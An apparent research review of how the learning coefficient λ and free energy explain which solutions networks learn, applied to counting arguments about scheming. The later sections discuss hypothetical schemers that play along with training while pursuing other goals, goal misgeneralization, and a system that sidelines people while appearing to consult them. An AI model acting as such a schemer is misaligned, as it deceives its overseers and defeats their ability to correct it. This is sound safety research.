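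Whether grokking happens can depend on how the data is split between training and validation. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a transformer on addition modulo 97 with half of the 9,409 pairs. With a random split, it grokked. They then kept a + b and b + a together, so that both were in the training set or both were in the validation set. With nothing else changed, validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions.

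Their explanation is that the region of weights with low training loss overlaps too little with the region with low validation loss, so training may not reach the overlap. A Bayesian could explain the result differently. A random split includes about 3,540 different sums, ignoring order, while the symmetric split includes about 2,380. A network that already treats a + b and b + a alike therefore has about a third fewer facts to memorise under the symmetric split, which makes memorising less complex relative to learning the general rule. Estimates of λ for both kinds of solution under each split would help test this explanation.

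### Measuring volume directly

λ also leaves out the free energy's constant term, which may be large in a big network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) avoid this problem by estimating a volume at a fixed tolerance. This volume is the probability that randomly initialized weights would land near a trained network and behave almost exactly as it does.

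Starting from the trained weights, Scherlis and Belrose choose random directions and measure how far they can go before the outputs change by more than a set amount. In a network with d weights, each direction's contribution to the estimated volume is proportional to the d-th power of that distance. A few directions with very long distances therefore dominate the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose say the simple estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. To improve it, they sample flat directions more often, using gradient information that common training algorithms already store.

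The estimated probability for a Pythia language model with 31 million weights is about 1 in 10^(360,000,000), which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. A file that listed every weight to 32 bits would be shorter. So the estimate may miss much of the volume, or the trained weights may be very unusual under the distribution used to initialize them.

Scherlis and Belrose report that overfitted networks, which do badly on new data, have smaller volumes, and that the volume shrinks as a language model trains. Both results fit the idea that volume measures simplicity. The first also directly compares better and worse solutions, which most studies of λ during training do not.

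They think training probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior. They consider it more realistic that the chance of ending up in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume under the prior, even if SGD doesn't sample fairly within the region. As background, they cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers drew random weights until a network fit the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

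Parity is a problem for this weaker claim too. Each additional example increases the complexity of memorising the data but not that of the parity rule. With enough examples, the rule should therefore have more volume than any memorising solution, yet SGD may still fail to find it.

### Task size and compression

Lakkapragada also checked whether estimates of λ grow with the size of a task as they should:

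| Model | Expected λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials of degree up to 1,000 | Half the number of coefficients | Too low, especially for narrow ranges of inputs |
| Linear networks of rank r with 100 inputs | r(200 − r)/2 | Right shape, but about 12% too low at r = 50 |
| ReLU autoencoders for data of dimension r | Unknown | Rises in a straight line with r (R² = 0.998) |

Lakkapragada suggests that the polynomial estimates are low because different polynomials can agree on a limited range of inputs, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients. A more likely reason is that on a narrow range, high powers of x are almost zero and almost indistinguishable, so the loss is nearly flat in many directions and the estimator misses them. The 500 training examples can also constrain at most 500 directions, which alone would halve the expected λ for the largest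 polynomials.

Urdshals and colleagues ran the tests on the largest networks, comparing λ with how well Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights can be compressed. They limited every weight to between −m and m and rounded it to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid, choosing m to keep the loss low. Then they looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the loss began to climb steeply at about that point. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

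The number of grid intervals needed rose linearly with the estimated λ over a large part of training, with R² = 0.98. The fits leave out some of the measured checkpoints, which the graphs show as transparent points. Urdshals and colleagues studied only checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, because the original training runs seemed unstable after that. For the 14-million-parameter and 70-million-parameter models, they also dropped step 90,000, where their rounding method failed.

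The fit is impressive but hard to interpret, because λ and the number of intervals both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that a plot against the training step looks much the same as the plot against λ. The correlation therefore doesn't show that λ predicts compressibility any better than the amount of training does. A stronger test would compare models with the same training step and loss but different values of λ.

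The experiment also doesn't check the absolute value of λ. With a tolerance of 0.5, the formula for the number of bits per weight gives λ/d, which can't exceed one half, while the coarsest grid in the scheme already uses two bits. This isn't a contradiction, because the formula leaves out constants, but it means the experiment can only test whether the two quantities rise together.

Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress, but the curve for the 6.9-billion-parameter model flattened late in training. Adding noise proportional to each weight gave the expected pattern, but adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave a more complicated one. Removing attention heads at random produced loss curves so irregular that the researchers didn't compare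 them with λ.

The estimates came from four random walks of only 100 to 200 steps each, so they may be too low. It is reassuring that the estimator and the rounding test agree in such large models, but both measure how much the loss rises when the weights move a little, so they could agree even if the estimates were far from the true λ.

### λ and program length

In his talk, Hoogland likens λ to the length of the program a network has learned. Most of these experiments don't test that comparison, because both measures would rank the solutions the same way. For example, the memorising solution of Carroll and colleagues has a higher λ than ridge regression, and its program is also longer because it must include a list of random numbers.

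The polygons are more informative. At small sample sizes, the posterior puts clearly more probability on the pentagon than on the hexagon, as the pentagon's lower λ predicts. A difference in program length couldn't easily explain this, because a program could specify either polygon in nearly the same number of bits, by stating the number of corners and then minimising the loss.

In a footnote, Lakkapragada describes a case in which the two measures seem to disagree. A wide ReLU network that memorised points from a sine wave had a lower estimated λ than a network that fitted the wave with sines and cosines, even though the second network's solution had a short formula and generalised. But the two networks had different architectures, and the footnote gives no figures, so the result is weak evidence about which solution training would favour within a single network.

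## Experiments on reinforcement learning agents

Arguments about scheming concern systems that act to achieve goals, but the networks in the experiments so far only predicted numbers, labels or text. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards and tested its main prediction in a small game.

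### Regret in place of loss

In reinforcement learning, a network with weights w follows a policy, which gives a probability for each possible action based on the observation the network receives. One episode in the environment produces a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions, which earns a total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.98, for example, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 2%. The regret G(w) is the gap between the highest expected reward the network can achieve and the expected reward of its current policy.

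Regret replaces the loss in the volume law, so λ now measures how fast the volume of weights shrinks as their regret approaches that of a given policy. The posterior is harder to carry over, because a reward isn't a probability and Bayes' rule doesn't cover it. Elliott and colleagues borrow a principle from control theory, which makes probability proportional to e^(−cost). The cost g(τ) of a trajectory τ is the best expected reward from its starting position minus the reward it actually earned. After n trajectories, the density of the generalized posterior is proportional to

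exp(−nβGₙ(w)) φ(w),

where φ is the prior, β is an inverse temperature and Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the regret.

A Bayesian learner needs this estimate for every possible w, but its trajectories come only from policies that someone has run, usually earlier versions of the same network. Importance sampling corrects for this. If policy wᵢ produced trajectory τᵢ, then

Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [ P(τᵢ | w) / P(τᵢ | wᵢ) ] g(τᵢ).

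The environment contributes the same factors to both probabilities, so they cancel and only the action probabilities remain. If the old policy took each of three actions with probability 0.5 and the new policy would take each with probability 0.9, the trajectory's weight is 1.8³, or about 5.8. Over 64 such actions the weight would exceed 10¹⁶, so a few trajectories could dominate the estimate. The experiments avoid this by always generating new trajectories from the current policy.

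With β = 1, the free energy near a policy w₀ is

Fₙ = nGₙ(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms.

As in supervised learning, a more complex policy with lower regret can overtake a simpler one as n grows. Here this happens once n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. Elliott and colleagues therefore predict that during SGD training, regret will drop suddenly between plateaus and λ will rise at each drop.

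Reward has an arbitrary unit, unlike a log-probability loss. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves λ unchanged but has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying β by ten. The theory therefore doesn't determine the sample size at which one policy replaces another until someone chooses a reward scale.

### Luck and other complications

The theorem requires that no possible trajectory receive more reward than the best expected reward from its starting position. Suppose the best action gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability. Its expected reward is 1, so a trajectory that receives 2 has a cost of −1, and the estimated regret of even a perfect policy fluctuates with luck. This problem disappears if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, because every trajectory of that policy then has a cost of zero. Starting positions can still be random,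 because the cost takes them into account. Elliott and colleagues say that going much beyond this case will require new techniques. This is a substantial restriction, because many real tasks involve chance.

The formula also requires a version of relatively finite variance. The first condition guarantees that optimal policies satisfy this requirement, but policies at other local minima have to be checked separately. The prediction about stages depends on these other policies, since every stage before the last is suboptimal.

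### The cheese gridworld

In the game, a mouse moves up, down, left or right on an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. The agent is a convolutional network that sees the whole grid. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Since there are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, they could compute the regret exactly.

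They varied the share of corner episodes from 30% to 60% and the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.99. This gave twelve settings, with 14 or 15 training runs in each. They then estimated λ in 25 runs at one setting, with a discount factor of 0.98 and 40% corner episodes. They chose this setting because it most often showed both expected transitions. A caption in the paper puts the share of corner episodes at about a third, but the stated setting implies 40%.

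| Phase | What the mouse does | Average estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition and the estimate of λ rose sharply, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The overall size of the weights grew steadily, without such steps. Elliott and colleagues also tested whether the estimate of λ was a linear function of the regret, and rejected that hypothesis (p ≈ 0.0001).

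All three phases appeared in 23 of the 25 runs. At other settings, some agents skipped phase 2, and with a discount factor of 0.99 and 30% or 40% corner episodes, all of them did. A few agents instead went through a different stage, behaving optimally only when the mouse was on one side of the cheese. In every run, the estimated λ drifted down during phase 3 while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

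### How far the Bayesian account explains the stages

The phases occur in the order the theory predicts, but their timing is a problem for the theory. Counting over all positions gives a phase 2 policy a regret of about 0.37 at the setting in the table. The estimates of λ for phases 2 and 3 differ by about 203. With β = 1, the posterior should therefore switch to phase 3 at about 4,600 trajectories, but a single training step uses 9,600. In the run that the paper presents in detail, the agent was still in phase 2 after 2,000 steps, or about 19 million trajectories.

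By then, phase 3's lower regret reduces its free energy by about 7 million relative to phase 2, while its higher λ adds only about 3,400. The constant term can't plausibly offset this difference, because the constants for the two phases would have to differ by more than 50 bits for each of the network's roughly 197,000 weights.

Setting β to about 1/4,000 would move the predicted switch close to 19 million trajectories, and this is allowed because the unit of reward is arbitrary. But a β chosen after the fact doesn't explain the timing unless the same value also fits other transitions. Elliott and colleagues treat the stages as a qualitative prediction and say that the relation between the posterior and SGD is still an open question.

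The way REINFORCE works suggests a simpler reason for the long plateaus. In phase 2, the mouse almost never turns back for a cheese it has passed. Turning back even occasionally would lower the regret, but REINFORCE can only reinforce actions the agent takes, so rare actions receive very little reinforcement, however useful they are. On this account, training is slow in phase 2, but phase 2 may not be a local minimum.

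The waiting times support the same conclusion. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of training steps before an agent moves from phase 1 to phase 2. Agents with a higher discount factor waited longer, which makes sense because the steps they waste in phase 1 reduce their return less. But in the fitted formula, each reduction of ten percentage points in the share of corner episodes delays the move by about 69 steps, even though, according to the paper, fewer corner episodes should strengthen the incentive to leave phase 1.

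The variance condition also seems to fail in phase 2. If the cheese is below or to the right of the mouse, a phase 2 policy misses it whether the mouse goes up first or left first. These two trajectories have the same regret, and both have a positive cost. The condition requires nearby weight settings with equal regret to give each such trajectory the same probability, so it fails if those settings can differ in how often the mouse takes each route. This is similar to Nagayasu and Watanabe's S-curve example, in which sampling noise could matter more than λ log n.

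The definition of λ doesn't depend on that condition, so the measurements can still be meaningful. However, they describe a large region around each policy. The sampler used nβ = 1,000, and dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average extra regret of the sampled policies. For phase 3 this is about 0.33, nearly as much as the regret of phase 2. The estimates show that the later policies are more sensitive to large disturbances, but they are weaker evidence about the exponent in the theorem, which describes policies with almost no extra regret.

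### Visible policies as goals

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that its developers didn't intend. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent trained only with cheese in the corner went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Their own phase 2 agent behaves similarly, although its training includes many episodes in which going to the corner fails. They note that if training had stopped at step 2,000, a designer who wanted a cheese-seeking agent would have had a misaligned one.

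They contrast this with the common view that an early policy is a rough version of the final one, which more training only refines. In their view, an early policy can use a fundamentally different algorithm, and training may stay at that policy because a simpler solution is better in the Bayesian sense at that amount of data. They call goal misgeneralization "arguably" an example. The timing above makes this explanation doubtful for the phase 2 plateau, but doesn't rule it out where the difference in regret is much smaller.

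The gridworld makes it unusually easy to compare goals. Each "goal" is a visible policy, defined by what the mouse does in every position, and one can measure both its regret and its λ without deciding whether the network represents a corner or wants anything. But this also means the experiment can't show whether an agent that goes to the corner is seeking it or just tends to move up and left. A schemer is a harder case, since it may behave the same way in training as an aligned system.

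Elliott and colleagues came closer to that case when they estimated λ again using only corner episodes, in which phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret. In many runs the estimate still spiked or changed direction at the transition between these phases, so it could detect a change that the measured regret did not show. But it varied much more within and between runs than the earlier estimate did. The result is evidence that something in the network changed, but not that one goal reliably has the lower λ. Weights that matter only when the cheese is elsewhere also have no effect on λ here, just like the dormant parts of a program.

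The main results also allow an informal comparison between λ and description length. The rule for phase 3 is to step towards the cheese. The rule for phase 2 has to include both the cheese and the corner, so in code it would probably be about as long. Description length therefore does not clearly explain why phase 2 comes first, whereas the estimates of λ for the two phases differ by a factor of 2.6. This favours λ as a description of the order of learning, though slow reinforcement of rare actions would produce the same order.

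Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to two other alignment concerns without testing either. A model that predicts human ratings might learn to favour longer answers because this is simpler than judging quality, and then pass the bias on to the agent it trains. An agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources everywhere because one general strategy is simpler than many specialised ones. Both suggestions depend on which policy has the lower λ, which the paper doesn't measure.

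### Choosing data to select a solution

The gridworld experiments show which policy comes first. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Murfet try to control which solution a network learns by changing its training data. They worked with supervised networks, but in their main experiment two rules fit the training data perfectly, which is mostly not the case in the gridworld.

The method uses susceptibilities. The susceptibility of a solution to a training example measures how much the estimated λ of that solution would change if the example became slightly more common. Researchers can compute it from the same random walks that they use to estimate λ, by checking how the loss on that example varies together with the overall loss. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the measured quantities by dμ = χ dh. Running this backwards gives

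dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. This is the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired change in the network. For two competing solutions, it roughly amounts to adding examples that raise the λ of the unwanted solution more than that of the wanted one.

The task was to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is properly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not nested. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. Its accuracy on the omitted strings is near 1 if it learned to check nesting and near 0 if it learned to compare counts.

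Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and compared the three that were best at nesting with the three that relied most on counting. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding these strings to the data should raise λ for the nesting rule. "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and mostly have more closing than opening ones when read from left to right. Adding these should raise λ for the counting rule. Both rules classify all these strings correctly, so adding them does not directly show which rule the researchers want.

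They replaced some of the negative examples with such strings and trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" strings moved training towards nesting, but less decisively. Measurements on 15 of the original networks confirmed the expected mechanism only in the first case, where λ rose for the nesting rule and hardly changed for the counting rule. In the second case λ fell for both rules, but it fell more for nesting, so the gap between them still moved in the intended direction. The researchers suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes very small changes.

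This is stronger evidence than a correlation during training, because the researchers predicted the effect of an intervention and observed it in networks trained with SGD. But it doesn't isolate the effect of λ. Both kinds of string also occur in the original distribution, at rates of about 500 and 3,700 per 100,000 random strings. The exact λ of a solution with zero loss doesn't depend on how common each example is, so the intervention changed the estimate at a finite scale, not λ itself. The added strings may also have made one rule harder for SGD to learn early in training, before the network reached either solution.

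The other main experiment in *Patterning* used the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied, and concerned its induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases. The researchers used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely connected with this circuit, gave those tokens zero, normal, double or quadruple weight in the loss, and trained four networks for each choice. With zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With quadruple weight, they formed earlier, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two. This is less surprising than the parentheses result, because removing these tokens from the loss also removes much of the benefit of the circuit.

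*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) reports a similar check on a transformer with 15 million weights. Susceptibilities suggested that data from some settings of a physical model were easier to learn from, and retraining on data shifted towards either end of the range supported this.

The amount of computation the method needs is one obstacle to wider use. Collecting the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the network once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, but they have not yet demonstrated the full method on one.

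Their proposals for alignment are also untested. They suggest raising the complexity of undesirable solutions, such as going to the corner instead of the cheese, and preventing networks from forming structures that support power-seeking or deception. They call these applications "prospective" and acknowledge that someone would first have to specify which structures are undesirable. The parentheses experiment began with networks that had already learned each rule, and used the omitted strings to tell them apart. Doing the same for scheming would require examples of schemers and a reliable way to recognise them.

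## Comparing the complexity of goals and concepts

The learning coefficient λ is defined for a particular setting of a model's weights, whereas arguments about scheming involve comparing goals. Using λ to compare the simplicity of two goals therefore requires specifying which weight settings give a model each goal.

### The region of a goal

One approach is to choose some inputs and score how far a network's behaviour on them falls short of pursuing a goal G. The region of G is then

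R(G) = { w : shortfall of w on G ≤ δ },

where δ is a tolerance. Integrating exp(−nℓₙ(w)) φ(w) over this region and taking minus the logarithm gives the goal's free energy. Its λ is the lowest local learning coefficient (LLC) among the best-fitting weights in the region. The choice of inputs, scoring rule and tolerance can each change which goal comes out simpler.

If all the inputs come from training, a schemer and a model with the intended goal fall in the same region because they behave identically on those inputs. Adding inputs from outside training, such as a convincing chance to escape oversight, separates them. Even then, a model that wants paperclips and one that wants staples may act alike until they have secured power. The number of distinct goals therefore depends on which inputs are included. The extra inputs help define the goals, but they do not affect the LLC of any particular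 weight setting, because the training loss does not depend on them.

Choosing a scoring rule requires deciding whether a goal is a pattern of behaviour or something inside the network. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that with enough proposals the system would pick plans that merely fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating, even though someone who looked inside might say that it aims to avoid lawsuits. They think goals are just a way of describing behaviour, which fits the definition above. A critic who thinks goals are real internal objects would need to define the region by the network's internal state.

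The tolerance matters most for behaviour that training never tests. Suppose goal A depends on 20 weights that training leaves free, and each must fall within a tolerance δ, measured as a fraction of its range. Goal B depends on only five such weights, but also needs one particular arrangement of connections out of 2⁵⁰ equally likely ones. Specifying A takes 20 log₂(1/δ) bits, and B takes 50 + 5 log₂(1/δ). At δ = 1/4 these are 40 and 60 bits, so A is simpler. At δ = 1/100 they are about 133 and 83 bits, so B is simpler. For weights that affect the training loss, the training data determine the tolerance, which shrinks as n grows. The data don't constrain the weights in this example, so someone has to choose the tolerance.

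### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Suppose goals A and B need the same settings of every weight that affects training, but different settings of a dormant part of the network whose prior is independent of the rest. Training doesn't change the distribution over the dormant part, so the posterior odds between the goals equal their prior odds, however many examples there are. Both goals have the same loss, λ and multiplicity, and they differ only in the constant term.

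The constant term also decides if the two goals occupy different stretches of one flat set of equally good weights. Let Z(A) be the integral of exp(−nℓₙ(w)) φ(w) over A's region. If the loss rises quadratically in r directions away from the set, then, apart from sampling noise and a factor common to both goals,

Z(A) ≈ (2π/n)^(r/2) ∫ φ(s) / √(det H(s)) ds,

where s runs over the part of the flat set in A's region and H(s) holds the second derivatives in the r directions. Both goals have λ = r/2. The odds depend on how much of the flat set each goal occupies, on the prior there, and on the curvature. If A and B have equal prior shares but the loss is four times less curved around A in ten directions, A is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times more probable.

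*Patterning* gives the free energy formula with its constant term, but then says the difference in λ alone determines the choice between solutions with equal loss. That is a good approximation when the values of λ differ and n is large, but it can't distinguish between solutions with equal λ.

When the goals differ only in a dormant part, the constant term is the number of bits needed to specify each goal in the architecture's own code. This resembles description length, and would roughly equal it in a network that stores its goal as a program whose unused bits can take any value. Other architectures may rank the goals differently. But in every case the odds between the goals stay fixed as the amount of data grows, as they do under the prior 2^(−K).

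Points on the same connected flat set can have different values of λ. For example, if the excess loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the best weights form two crossing lines. Away from the crossing, λ is 1/2 along the line w₁ = 0 and 1/4 along the line w₂ = 0. Two goals on different lines would therefore have different values of λ, even though the loss stays constant along the path between them.

| How the two goals compare in training | What decides between them | Effect of more data on the odds |
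|---|---|---|
| Same outputs, same constraints on the weights | The constant term | None |
| Same outputs, but one fixes more weights | The difference in λ | They grow as a power of n |
| Different outputs and different losses | λ at first, then the loss | They eventually favour the better fit |

### Pointing at a concept the network already has

A capable network needs most of its concepts whatever its goal is. Carlsmith calculates that if 1% of a trillion-parameter model represents at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each uses at most about a million parameters. Those parameters could add up to 500,000 to λ. But a schemer has to understand honesty too, so this amount cancels when its λ is compared with that of a model that aims to be honest.

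What remains is the conditional complexity of the goal, which one can define as

λ(goal | world model) = λ(world model with goal) − λ(world model alone).

Suppose a network sets its goal with a pointer, a list of 100 weights that picks out one direction in its internal representations. If training behaviour depends on all 100, the pointer adds 50 to λ, whether the direction stands for a simple concept or a complicated one.

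Carlsmith raises this question about description length. Pleasure may be a simpler concept than *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, but that doesn't explain why it would be easier to point at. He suggests that the model might store its concepts in a numbered database with the simple ones first. Pleasure might be entry 15 and *wabi-sabi* entry 125,355, so their addresses would take about 4 and 17 bits. He doesn't put much trust in this explanation because it depends on how the network happens to store its concepts. The 100-weight pointer has the same λ whichever of the two concepts it points at.

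Frequency also affects the two measures differently. In an efficient code, a concept that a program mentions twice as often gets a name one bit shorter. In a network, if twice as many training examples depend on the pointer, the loss becomes twice as curved in each of the pointer's 100 weights. This doesn't change λ, but the weights have to be more precise, which adds half a bit per weight to the constant term, or 50 bits in total.

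All this assumes that the goal sits in a separate part of the network. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a part, since networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks built from reusable modules. If they are right, the conditional λ can still be defined as the difference in λ between two whole networks, but nobody could find it by examining a pointer.

### Measuring one part of a network

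Researchers can already estimate something close to a conditional λ. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) apply the volume law to only a chosen set of weights V, freezing the rest, and can also replace the training distribution with another distribution q′. The refined LLC is the exponent with which the volume of settings of V shrinks as their loss on q′ approaches the loss at the trained weights. They estimate it with the usual random walk, but vary only the weights in V and compute the loss on data from q′.

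Wang and colleagues applied this to the attention heads of a small two-layer language model. The estimates for different heads rose in similar ways at first, then separated into groups, and an automatic clustering of the curves matched the heads' eventual jobs. In the second layer, heads with low estimates had jobs that are easy to describe, such as matching brackets or continuing a repeated phrase. Heads with high estimates had memorised many common token sequences, and the more they had memorised, the higher the estimate. They note that this ordering agrees with an intuitive sense of how long a description of each head would be.

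Two induction heads, which continue repeated phrases, had almost the same complexity estimate on ordinary text, but one had a significantly higher estimate on computer code. The researchers predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code, then switched off each head in turn to see which of the model's predictions got worse. The examples that depended most on the head with the higher estimate did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

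These results suggest that λ and description length agree for individual components, at least when the components do tasks as different as memorising and copying. However, Wang and colleagues trust only the ranking of their estimates, and comparing goals would take more than a ranking if one goal needs fewer weights in one part of the network but more in another.

Refined LLCs also don't add up as description lengths do. The length of a program for two objects is, up to a small correction, the length for the first plus the length for the second given the first. But if a network has loss (w₁ + w₂ − 3)², each weight has a refined LLC of 1/2 when the other is frozen, and the pair's LLC is also 1/2, not 1. The sum can also be too low. If the loss is w₁²w₂² and both weights are zero, changing either weight alone doesn't affect the loss, so both refined LLCs are 0, although the pair's LLC is 1/2.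 A "goal component" could therefore have a low refined LLC only because the frozen weights happen to make it irrelevant.

For goals, one would want q′ to include situations outside training. The definition requires the trained weights to be a local minimum on q′, which they usually won't be if the labels are the outputs the developers wanted. Using the network's own outputs as labels solves this, because the network then fits them perfectly. (Wang and colleagues did something similar when they used a smaller model as the source of the data.) The result would measure how precisely the weights must be set to preserve the network's behaviour in those situations. It still wouldn't give the posterior odds, because training never required that precision.

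### A concept and a cruder proxy

In the parentheses task in *Patterning*, the concept is proper nesting, and a cruder proxy for it is equal counts of opening and closing parentheses. The omitted strings, such as "))((", are the extra inputs that define the regions, and accuracy on them is the score. In code, the nesting rule is the counting rule plus the condition that, reading from left to right, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones.

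A network could add this condition as a final check after comparing the counts. In the original training data, every string with equal counts is also nested, so the check never changes an answer. As long as the check still accepts nested strings, small changes to it don't affect the loss. This network has the same λ as one that only compares the counts, and any penalty for the check is part of the constant term.

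Another network could learn nesting by first rejecting any string in which closing parentheses outnumber opening ones at any point, then rejecting any string that leaves a parenthesis open at the end. Any string with more closing than opening parentheses overall fails this network's first test, so that test affects how well the network fits the training data, and its weights add to λ.

The measurements suggest that the trained networks were closer to this second design. Adding "almost nested" strings raised the estimated λ for the nesting networks but hardly raised it for the counting ones. If the nesting check had been an unused addition to a counter, the estimate would probably have changed similarly for both. The closing parentheses in these strings outnumber the opening ones only at the very end, reading from left to right, which makes the strings hard for a network that relies on the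 check. This may explain the rise, though *Patterning* does not test that explanation.

Because both rules fit every mixture of training strings, description length ranks the proxy as simpler whichever mixture the researchers use. It therefore cannot explain why changing the mixture changed which rule the networks learned. A measure that depends on the training data can at least explain such a change, although the experiment changed only the finite-scale estimate of λ.

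The comparison changes if the proxy fails on even a few training examples. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* recalls an agent that learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in 2% of episodes, and running right loses half a point on average in those episodes. That is an average loss of 0.01 per episode across all of training, or 10,000 over a million episodes. If reward enters the free energy as a negative loss, coin-seeking could have a λ about 700 higher than running right and still hold more of the posterior.

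### Simple solutions that fit slightly worse

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their main warning about alignment on such proxies. They imagine developers who train a model on a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications. One aligned way of behaving fits this material better than any other, but the model may still learn a shortcut that complies on most inputs and ignores the subtle cases, because the shortcut has a much lower λ.

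Suppose, for example, that the shortcut fails on one input in 10,000 and adds 5 to the loss each time, so its average loss is 0.0005 higher. If its λ is 1,000 lower, it holds more of the posterior until n/log n reaches 1,000/0.0005, or two million, which takes about 35 million examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that pruning or rounding the weights for use on small devices could make the problem worse, since it trades some accuracy for a simpler network.

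They worry about more than crude behaviour, because real data may contain strong patterns that nobody wants a model to act on. For example, a very capable system might learn that human decisions are comparatively poor and then sideline people while appearing to consult them. If one such pattern helps with many predictions, a network can use the same weights for all of them.

More data, or more examples of the subtle cases, will eventually favour the aligned solution if it fits better. But a schemer that performs perfectly in training has no extra loss, so no number of examples will let the aligned solution overtake it by fitting better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also assume that the lower-order terms cancel, but only those terms could distinguish between goals with the same loss and the same λ.

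### What a counting argument should count

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that get the 992 training problems right, a vanishingly small share get even half of the others right, yet the network generalised to new problems.

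Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so an inability to represent them does not explain why trained networks generalise. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fail in this way and found them close in weight space to networks that generalise well. They conclude that the flaw in the counting argument is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes, and they see no basis for applying it to training.

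Hubinger replied in the comments that they had counted functions when they should have counted programs. Their argument counts each function once, however many programs compute it. Among programs of a fixed length, more compute a short rule than a long one, because a short rule leaves more bits free. If the rule in the addition example takes 1,000 bits, about 2^(−1,000) of all programs compute it. Memorising 992 sums takes 992 × log₂ 19,999, or about 14,200 bits, even though the answers to all other problems can then be anything. All the memorising programs together therefore make up only about 2^(−14,200) of the total, so a count of programs correctly predicts generalisation.

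So the addition example refutes arguments that count functions, but not all counting arguments, and it doesn't show that the count favours schemers. Belrose and Pope answered that nothing connects reasoning about programs to real networks, and Belrose expects that whatever kind of simplicity networks favour is unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity. Hubinger said he used program length because it is easy to reason about. He would be happy to count weight settings instead, but thought nobody understood them well enough.

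The two sides agree more on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests. The free energy measures how many weight settings there are, weighted by the prior and by how well they fit. It doesn't require assuming that all functions or goals are equally likely. In these terms, the argument that a schemer could want almost anything is a claim about how many weights training leaves unconstrained.

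### The scheming argument in both measures

The argument starts from the premise that many goals would lead a network to perform well in training. This holds equally under both measures, but its consequences differ. If a schemer plays along with training regardless of its ultimate goal, the weights that store that goal can change without affecting the loss. The 100-weight pointer then adds nothing to the schemer's λ, while the pointer in a model that acts directly on the intended goal adds the full 50.

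A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes the same idea for programs. A program could stop after "the goal is" and take as its goal whatever is in the next part of the computer's memory. If naming a particular goal takes 50 bits, such programs are 50 bits shorter, which gives schemers fixed odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1. With the pointer, the difference is 50 log₂ n bits, or about 1,000 bits at a million examples. In this toy model, replacing description length with λ makes the argument for scheming stronger.

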